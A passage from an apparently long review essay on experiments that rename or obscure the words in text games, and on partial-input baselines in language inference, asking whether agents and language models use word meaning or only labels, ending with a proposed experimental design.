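Most models played the renamed game about as well as the original. But they often recognized it, so they could still have used memorized strategies. Renaming a well-known game does not prevent recall if a model can identify the game from its rules.

Rada and Lisý argue that recall can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26 percent of its summaries when the numbers had to reach 30, yet 99 percent of its moves were optimal. This is good evidence, but a model can recognize a game without naming it. GPT-5.4 named tic-tac-toe in only 49 percent of summaries in the B and W version, which keeps the same board and rules, so the true recognition rates are probably higher than the naming rates. A sharper test would compare, within one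 version, the moves in summaries that name the game with the moves in those that don't.

The river story lowered the scores of Flash Lite and Qwen by more than 20 points. Failure to recognize the game doesn't explain this well, because Flash Lite's recognition rate fell by only 7 points between the version with numbers to 30 and the story, while its share of optimal moves fell by 29 points. The story uses the same numbers and sums as the second version, which both models played almost perfectly, so something about the story itself must have made the game harder for them.

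Most models did better on the second version than on the original. Rada and Lisý attribute this to the magic square being a famous puzzle, so the new version was also familiar. Renaming a game can thus replace one source of recall with another.

A model can also use more tokens to reach a similar score in a renamed game. GPT-5.4 produced about 807 tokens per move in the original and 3,588 in the river story, mostly reasoning, while its share of optimal moves barely changed. GPT-5 nano went from 7,248 tokens per move to 15,518. A model with a tight output limit might have done much worse in the story.

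### Three kinds of new names in 35 games

Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a model to recognize from its rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) compares three ways of renaming 35 games of very different sizes, including chess, checkers and Pac-Man.

The models received the complete rules in a formal language, along with five moves. Rather than play the games, they had to write out the resulting state as a list of facts, such as which piece is on which square. A program computed the correct state for comparison. The renaming replaced every term except the keywords of the formal language, and each term kept its new name throughout. In one version "cell" became "term12", in another "openvessel", and in the third "AoinIj6".

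There are two scores. The overlap between the correct set of facts Y and the model's answer Y′ is

J = |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y ∪ Y′|

that is, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the correct state has ten facts and the model gives nine of them plus one wrong one, the overlap is 9/11, or .82. The other score is the share of answers that are exactly right, and this answer would count as a failure. The table gives the average overlap, then the share of exact answers.

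| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .87 / .73 | .84 / .59 | .69 / .39 | .49 / .13 |
| Random strings | .90 / .64 | .82 / .41 | .35 / .08 | .34 / .06 |
| Numbered placeholders | .82 / .58 | .78 / .43 | .30 / .08 | .29 / .01 |
| Dictionary words | .85 / .52 | .77 / .31 | .24 / .01 | .26 / .00 |

All three versions remove the same original names, but the models score differently on them. Random strings gave the highest overlap for every model. Their lead is less clear in exact answers, where placeholders did very slightly better for Gemini Flash and GPT-OSS. Dictionary words gave the fewest exact answers for all four models.

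Świechowski and colleagues think the dictionary words did badly because their everyday meanings conflict with the rules. Placeholders have no such meanings, but "term12" and "term13" are easy to confuse, while random strings are all clearly different. Misleading pictures similarly slowed human players more than plain blocks did in the platform game of Dubey and colleagues. However, the dictionary words came from a neutral list about nature, geography and household objects, not one chosen to mislead, and compounds such as "horizoncrystal" (for "color") may be awkward for other reasons.

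The paper's description of the overall loss as mild is fair only for the Gemini models. For Gemini Pro, the difference in exact answers between the original names and random strings isn't statistically significant. GPT-OSS lost about four fifths of its exact answers even with the best new names. Llama's losses aren't significant either, but it had few exact answers to lose, much like DRRN in BabyAI-Text. The task also gets harder with more moves. With placeholders, Gemini Pro's rate of exact answers was about 9 points below its rate with original names after one move, and 18 points below after ten.

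Familiar names can also cause errors, because models rely on what they know about how such games usually work. The written rules of a game called farmers omit the common-sense rule that a player who buys one kind of goods loses any other kind they were holding. The models applied this rule anyway and got the state wrong. In a small checkers game, the rules carry only the black squares over to the next state, but the models often listed the white ones too.

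In full-size checkers, Gemini Pro's share of exact answers rose from 65 to 90 percent when placeholders replaced the original names, while Gemini Flash's fell from 55 to 35 percent. Pro's gain may partly be chance, because the rates move in steps of 5 points, which suggests only 20 test cases per game.

Some errors were unrelated to the names or rules. In battlebrushes, one of the larger games, Gemini Pro had the right facts but repeatedly misplaced the brackets. With the original names, its average overlap and its rate of exact answers there were both .30, so the other 70 percent of its answers must have scored zero. Such failures help explain how random strings could give Gemini Pro a higher average overlap than the original names but fewer exact answers.

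### A vault full of nonsense words

Replacing names with random strings hurt performance most in a game that Claude Opus 4.8 played turn by turn. The game, from *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026), is set in a vault with about ten locked doors. Examining a door yields some kind of shard and the key to a random door. The agent can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can find the one pair of shards that combines into a machine that makes keys.

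The researchers wanted to know whether models would think of building the machine, so they renamed the doors, keys, shards and machine to keep the models from relying on games like Minecraft. First they tried three naming schemes, with 40 episodes each and the same vaults every time:

| Labels | Example | Episodes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 |
| Pronounceable nonsense | mifkand | 24 of 40 |
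| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 |

The nonsense words led Claude to invent a fantasy game. In one episode, it made up a hint about fusing three things into a "masterglyph", then added a "rune-sphere" that resets the vault and a "wardbane" to destroy it. None of these exist in the game. Claude also wrote its own victory messages. The score alone does not show this, since 24 solved episodes is practically the same as 26, and some of the successes came from brute force.

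With random strings, Claude lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist, although the game was no harder than before. A simple strategy is to keep examining doors until every key has turned up. With ten doors, this takes 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 examinations on average, plus ten actions to open the doors. The game allows 1.2 times that total, or 47 actions, which leaves 37 for examining and gives the strategy an 81 percent chance of success. Claude fell short of that rate even with single letters. The strategy only requires repeating the right labels, not knowing what a key or a shard is.

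A score of zero is therefore weak evidence about the effect of losing meaning, because single letters have no more meaning than random strings. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues conclude that labels must suggest nothing and still be easy to copy. Part of the gap may come from the game's error handling, which ends an episode after four consecutive turns without a readable command. Only the random strings contain capital letters, so the published logs are also worth checking for commands that the program rejected because of capitalization.

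The formal games and the vault both used random strings of similar length, but the results were opposite. In the formal games, the model was given all the rules and answered once, while in the vault it had to keep track of the strings over dozens of turns, and one mistake could lead to another. The studies also used different models, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. Invented words aren't always a problem, since Flan-T5 did nearly as well with "faze dax" after its reward training.

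*Lomekwi* has no version with ordinary names such as "door" and "key", so its results show how much the choice of label matters, but not how much worse Claude did without ordinary names.

### One word for everything

Another way to hide meaning is to use the same neutral word for every object. In *TextAtari*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) turned 23 Atari games into text by reading the positions of objects from the game's memory and putting them into sentences. In their "obscured" condition, a program replaces nouns such as "ghost", "paddle" and "ball" with "item". Three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama3.1-8B) played the games for up to 1,000 steps with five random seeds.

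This removes the distinction between objects as well as the meaning of their names. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, and both would become "item". Hash codes would keep the two distinct. A lower score could therefore mean that the model could not distinguish the objects. MIN-OB had the same problem when it was given only the name of a place.

The condition also keeps some of the meaning, because the prompt still opens with an ordinary description of the game and its goal. A model that recognizes Breakout from the description could guess which item is the ball from how it moves.

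Li and colleagues present the results for the obscured games as bar charts for each game and model. The models scored less than a tenth of what people do in more than 90 percent of the test settings, so these comparisons show little. Adding a game manual or a record of expert play more than doubled scores on average, so the models could make some use of extra information.

### New names for the same signals

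In all these games, a good move stays good whatever the objects are called. This is less obvious when two players have to coordinate, because the names can help them choose the same plan. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using a small game called Cat & Dog.

Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

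Removing the wall gives them 10 − 5 = 5 points for certain. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way before he guesses, a signal gives them an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 points. Without a shared convention, removing the wall is the best plan.

Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it more than 95 percent of the time when the animal was a dog. Grok 4.1 Fast always turned the light on regardless of the animal, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

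The researchers then changed the signals to a red and a blue light, and in another version translated the whole description into German. The payoffs stayed the same. With colored lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point instead, and did so even more in the German version. Grok kept sending signals that carried no information.

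These changes can't have worked by removing meaning, because a red light is as ordinary as a light that is on. The labels aren't hard to copy either. Hayler and colleagues conclude that wording influences the models arbitrarily. That seems right for Cat & Dog, because the safe plan is equally good in every version.

Another change to the prompt had a larger effect. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 percent of cases. This change adds information, so it isn't a renaming test. A copy might well choose the same convention, which would make signaling worth 10 points. But GPT-5.2 then turned the light on for both animals, so its signal was useless even to a copy.

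In other coordination games, using labels can be sensible. Hayler and colleagues also had models write a complete strategy as a program, and in one game these programs coordinated almost perfectly by matching letters and numbers in order. In another, the program had to pick either the lever worth the most points (1.01) or one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more points.

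Translation can break such a convention even when both players follow the same rule. In English "cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). If one program uses English and the other German, and both assign the first signal to the animal whose name comes first alphabetically, they will read the light in opposite ways.

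## What each kind of test can and cannot show

Each alteration of a game's text removes some information and leaves the rest, so a score on altered text is hard to interpret without knowing what information the agent still had. The table compares seven alterations. "String identity" means that equal texts stay equal and different texts stay different. "Resemblance" means that texts that share words still share words afterwards. "Outside knowledge" is whatever a player may know about the words before the first game.

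| Alteration | String identity | Word order and repetition | Resemblance between texts | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Location-only text | No, many observations become the same | Only in place names and commands | Only in place names and commands | Only from place names and commands |
| Shuffled vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Yes, if each text always gets the same new wording | No | Partly | Yes |
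| Synonyms | Mostly, though two words can get the same synonym | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the synonym fits |
| Invented nouns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the nouns |
| Misleading names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but wrong for the renamed things |

The alterations are most informative when compared in pairs. A pretrained model may do badly on hashed text because it can't use its knowledge of the words, or because hashing removes the overlap between one description and the next. Comparing its scores on English and on a shuffled vocabulary measures how much having the right words helps. The difference between its scores on shuffled and hashed text then measures how much everything else in the text helps. DRRN needs only the second comparison because it starts with random word vectors, so shuffling can't change its average score.

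It is also useful to compare invented nouns with misleading names, because both remove the right associations but only misleading names supply wrong ones. If an agent plays worse when a lamp is named "sword" than when it is named "dax", the agent is probably using what it knows about swords. This assumes that both names are equally easy to handle, which is risky given how much the choice of label mattered in the vault game and the formal games.

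Paraphrases and synonyms are the only alterations in the table that a fluent reader should handle as well as the original text. A person who understood the original perfectly would still struggle with hashed or shuffled text, so an agent's failure on those versions is not evidence of poor understanding. Location-only text tests whether the agent needs the details of an observation.

### "Not needed" and "not used"

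HASH matched DRRN without the meaning of a single word, so DRRN's score can't certify understanding.

DRRN may still use word meaning when it gets English, even if it scores as well on hashed text, because two agents can reach the same score in different ways.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues have an exact formula for this in their vault game, which an agent can win with or without the machine that makes keys:

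S = C × R × E + G

Here S is the chance of winning. C is the chance that the agent ever holds both parts of the machine, R the chance that it then builds the machine, and E the chance that it wins after building it. G is the chance of winning without the machine. An agent with C = 0.9, R = 0.8, E = 0.9 and G = 0 wins 65 percent of its games. An agent with the same C and E but with R = 0.1 and G = 0.57 also wins 65 percent, though it rarely builds the machine. In practice, success generally rose with model size, but Claude Opus built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku.

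Researchers had a similar argument about natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Programs that get only the hypothesis do much better than chance, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues to the answer in them. Words such as "no" and "sleeping" often appear in contradictions. Many researchers suspected that programs trained on both sentences also rely on these clues and ignore the premise.

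Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether the language model RoBERTa ignores the premise. It got 70 percent right when trained on hypotheses alone and 91 percent when trained on both sentences. They then rewrote premises by hand so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, the hypothesis says a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, the original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, and the new premise has her on its back in the Sahara. A program that ignored the premise would keep its old answer. RoBERTa gave the right new answer for 73 percent of the 300 rewritten pairs, but for only 42 percent of those that changed from "neither" to "implied".

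Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a good score on part of the input is a warning sign that a model might ignore the rest, but doesn't prove that it does. Likewise, a good HASH score doesn't prove that an agent given the real text ignores word meaning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests language models that look for the mistake in a record of an agent's actions, also distinguishes between whether a cue exists and whether a model uses it.

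Whether a model uses an available shortcut can depend on the data. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with one from another random example, which nearly always makes "neither entailment nor contradiction" the right answer. On the inference dataset MNLI, fine-tuned models changed their answer between 47 and 82 percent of the time. In reading comprehension, they changed it more than 95 percent of the time, even though models given only part of the input also did well on that task.

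The same experiments show that two models can reach the same score in different ways. Two versions of the language model T5-large were each right on 89.3 percent of ordinary MNLI examples. The first changed its answer for 71.5 percent of the mismatched pairs, while the second, which had also trained on mismatched pairs, changed its answer for 99.7 percent.

A low score for HASH would have been just as easy to misread. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added a code word to each sentence of an inference pair. For example, codes A and B together mean "implied", and A and F together mean "contradiction". A program that sees both sentences can answer every question without understanding either, even though it couldn't beat chance with only one. Similarly, HASH could have failed even if DRRN made no use of meaning, because DRRN might have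 needed only to detect that two descriptions share most of their words, which hashing hides.

### Training text and scoring text

Elazar and colleagues sort their tests by what a model gets in training and what it gets when they score it. The same arrangement works for text games:

| | Scored on the original text | Scored on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the original text** | The ordinary score, which any use of words can produce | After-training test: examines the agent in question, but the altered text may be unfamiliar to it |
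| **Trained on altered text** | Reverse test: shows whether the agent's skills carry over to ordinary words | Retraining test: shows what score is possible with the information that remains |

The 2021 experiment fills the top left and bottom right cells. It could not fill the other two because HASH has no encoder for English and DRRN's encoder cannot make use of a code. An experiment with a shuffled vocabulary could fill all four, since the same network can process both kinds of text, but the VirtualHome experiment filled only the same two cells as the 2021 experiment.

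Only the top right cell concerns the trained agent itself, and both failure and success there can be ambiguous. An agent trained on English would fail on shuffled text whether it had used the words as labels or for their meaning, because it has never seen these sequences. Success is ambiguous when the new text shares words with the old, as the 2016 paraphrases did.

Elazar and colleagues avoid unfamiliar input by swapping in real text from another example, and an experimenter could do the same in Zork I. When the player is in the living room with the lantern, the experimenter would replace the inventory text with a real inventory that lacks it. Every line would still be familiar to the agent. If the agent's value for "down" fell, the agent would be using the inventory, and if the value stayed the same, the agent would be ignoring it.

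But HASH could pass this test too, because it has a separate code for the inventory. Swapping in familiar text shows which information an agent uses. Only a rewording that shares few words with the original can show that the agent uses more than labels. Elazar and colleagues note that a model could pass their own test in a similar way, by checking whether the two sentences share words.

### What the scores leave out

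Most of the DRRN comparisons cover so little play, and so few training runs, that a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment needs about

n = 16 × (s/δ)²

runs of each agent, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. If runs on Zork I vary by 5 points, detecting a difference of 4 points takes 25 runs of each agent. The 2021 experiment had three.

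Testing an agent only on the games it trained on does not show whether it can play new ones. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games*, trained agents on 100 generated games of one kind (coin collecting, treasure hunting or cooking) and then tested them on 20 new ones. Success on the training games was a very weak predictor of success on the new games, where scores were generally below 0.4.

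Agents that learned their word vectors from scratch did best on the training games but poorly on new ones. On the new games, most types of encoder did better with pretrained vectors from FastText or BERT. An experimenter who tested only on the training games would have concluded that outside knowledge of words was useless. However, the results on new games are noisy, and Chen and colleagues found no clear pattern among the encoders themselves.

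A valid-action list tells the agent which actions are possible, and working that out may be the harder part of its task. In the formal games of Świechowski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the state after one move exactly in 96 percent of cases, but it produced the exact set of legal moves in only 84 percent, and in chess in only 15 percent. These games are not text adventures, but they also require a player to work out what is possible before choosing a move. *AutoHarness* (2026), which tests automatically written helper programs on 145 text-based games, removed the "Available Moves" hints from some of them. With the hints, the program could copy the legal moves, and it got better results.

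Finally, a score from the end of training doesn't show how long the agent took to reach it. Suppose that two agents both reach 35 points, one after 20,000 steps and the other after 80,000, and stay there until step 100,000. If both improve in a straight line from zero, their average scores over training are 31.5 and 21 points. Knowledge of words is likely to show up as faster learning, because it saves an agent some trial and error. In the experiments of Gruppi and colleagues, agents with frozen language models settled at a stable score sooner than the hash and GloVe agents. In VirtualHome, English also had a small lead with 500 demonstrations, but not with 20,000.

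### "Wants the treasure" and "avoids the troll"

Yao and colleagues' experiment leaves open how DRRN uses English, so they are right to caution in their ethics statement that agents trained on reward might lack humanlike language understanding. They also write there that decision-making agents' objectives and understanding of the world should align with people's. This is the closest they come to discussing how natural it is to describe these agents in the game's own vocabulary, such as by writing that an agent wants the treasure or avoids the troll.

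"Avoids the troll" can be a good summary of an agent's behavior. Someone who has watched the agent leave the troll's room in fifty episodes can use the phrase to predict what it will do in the next, and the phrase is much shorter than a list of Q-values.

But the summary would fit HASH equally well. If HASH reliably left that room, a researcher who could see the English text alongside the codes could truthfully report that it avoids the troll, although the agent never received a word for a troll. The word comes from the researcher's copy of the game, so the description's accuracy is not evidence that the agent has a concept of a troll.

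If we say that an agent wants or avoids something, we are also predicting what it will do in new situations. A person who avoids jumping off one cliff will avoid jumping off the next, even if the text calls it a precipice. An agent that uses words only as labels has to learn about each cliff separately, and a new description of the same cliff is enough to make it fail. The hash agent of Gruppi and colleagues scored zero in a reworded Zork I, so any earlier claim about what it wanted would no longer have been true.

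An agent's groupings of words may not match the English ones. Gruppi and colleagues' map of word vectors places "bloody axe" near "kitchen" after training on reward, though this is weak evidence. If the agent does group these two phrases together, a description in terms of weapons and rooms would predict its behavior badly.

The claim that an agent "wants the treasure" is also hard to test in Zork I because treasures earn points. An agent might fully understand the word "treasure" and still pursue only the points. Testing whether it wants the treasure or the points would require a version of the game in which treasures earn no points and worthless objects do.

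A description of an agent is safest when it claims no more than the agent's behavior supports. Flan-T5 in BabyAI-Text still found objects when their names were replaced with invented ones, so "goes to the object named in the goal" describes it better than "looks for keys".

Language models can also describe their own play in the game's words, but these descriptions are not fully reliable. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), models had to work out from examples which weapon or ritual defeats which guardian, act on the rule in a text game, and state the rule. The rank correlation between the quality of the stated rule and success in the game was 0.54 for the models and 0.85 for a small group of people. Some models did fairly well in the game but gave almost no correct account of the rule. In some tasks, they could do this by copying an item from the examples.

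### An experiment that could close the gap

To find out whether a trained agent uses meaning, one would have to give the same agent new games in several matched versions and measure how fast it learns each one. *HERO'S JOURNEY* comes closest among existing studies. Its games are new, their names can be ordinary ("dragon-blooded") or invented ("krev_A"), and its score rewards efficiency. The success rate is multiplied by

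(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

where *n* is the number of attempts that trying everything would take, and *t* is the number the player used. With *n* = 9, a player who succeeds at the first attempt gets 1, at the third 0.25 and at the ninth 0.

Invented names made almost no difference to the two models that Zheng and colleagues tested this way. But the games' hidden rules are arbitrary, and a player can't work out what size of weapon defeats a ranger or a berserker from knowing what those words mean, so ordinary names could not help much. A better set of games would mix arbitrary puzzles with ones in which everyday knowledge helps, such as knowing to take a lamp into a dark cellar.

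Each game would come in four versions with the same rules, map and rewards: English, whole texts replaced by hash codes, a shuffled vocabulary, and misleading names. The labels should be easy to copy. They would have to stay the same across episodes of a game so that players could learn them, but every new game should have a fresh set. If every game used the same mapping, an agent could learn the altered vocabulary as a language, as GPT-2 apparently did in VirtualHome. A fifth version could change only the key nouns, as *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) does in a potion game, where "potion" becomes "dax" and "ingredient" becomes "blicket" while the remaining instructions stay in plain English.

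Removing the valid-action list is awkward in the hashed version, because no player could work out which code to type. One solution is a fixed menu of every combination of verb and object in the game, plus the directions. Eight verbs, ten objects and four directions give 84 commands. The menu would be the same at every step and in every version, and most commands would have no effect at any given moment. Players would learn from it which objects exist somewhere in the game, but nothing about the current situation. The other versions could also include a separate condition in which agents write their own commands.

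People would play the same games, each person in only one version, as in the platform game of Dubey and colleagues. That study also shows why learning curves are worth recording. When the platforms looked unfamiliar but resembled each other, players started slowly and then progressed quickly. When every platform looked different, players were still exploring slowly near the end. A shuffled vocabulary would probably produce the first pattern, and hash codes the second.

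The curves should be separate for each game, because averages can hide large differences. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and a computer model had ten lives to learn each of ten new video games. The median person solved nine games and the model solved all ten, but in one game that required fast planning, the model typically completed four levels while people typically completed none.

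For an agent trained on other games in English, the three ways of using words lead to different predictions:

| How the agent uses words | Expected learning speed in new games |
|---|---|
| As labels only | About the same in all four versions |
| Through resemblances within the new game | English, shuffled and misleading about equal, hashed slower |
| Through knowledge from other games or pretraining | English faster than shuffled, misleading slowest at first |

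Training further agents on shuffled games and testing them on English ones would fill the remaining cell of the two-by-two table.

Unfamiliar wording could still slow an agent down in the altered versions, even with misleading names, because familiar words can form odd phrases such as "turn on sword". Odd wording should slow the agent about equally on the lamp puzzles and the arbitrary ones, but losing everyday knowledge should slow it only on the lamp puzzles, where that knowledge helps. If an agent lost its lead on the lamp puzzles but not on the arbitrary ones, that would be good evidence that it had been using what the words mean.
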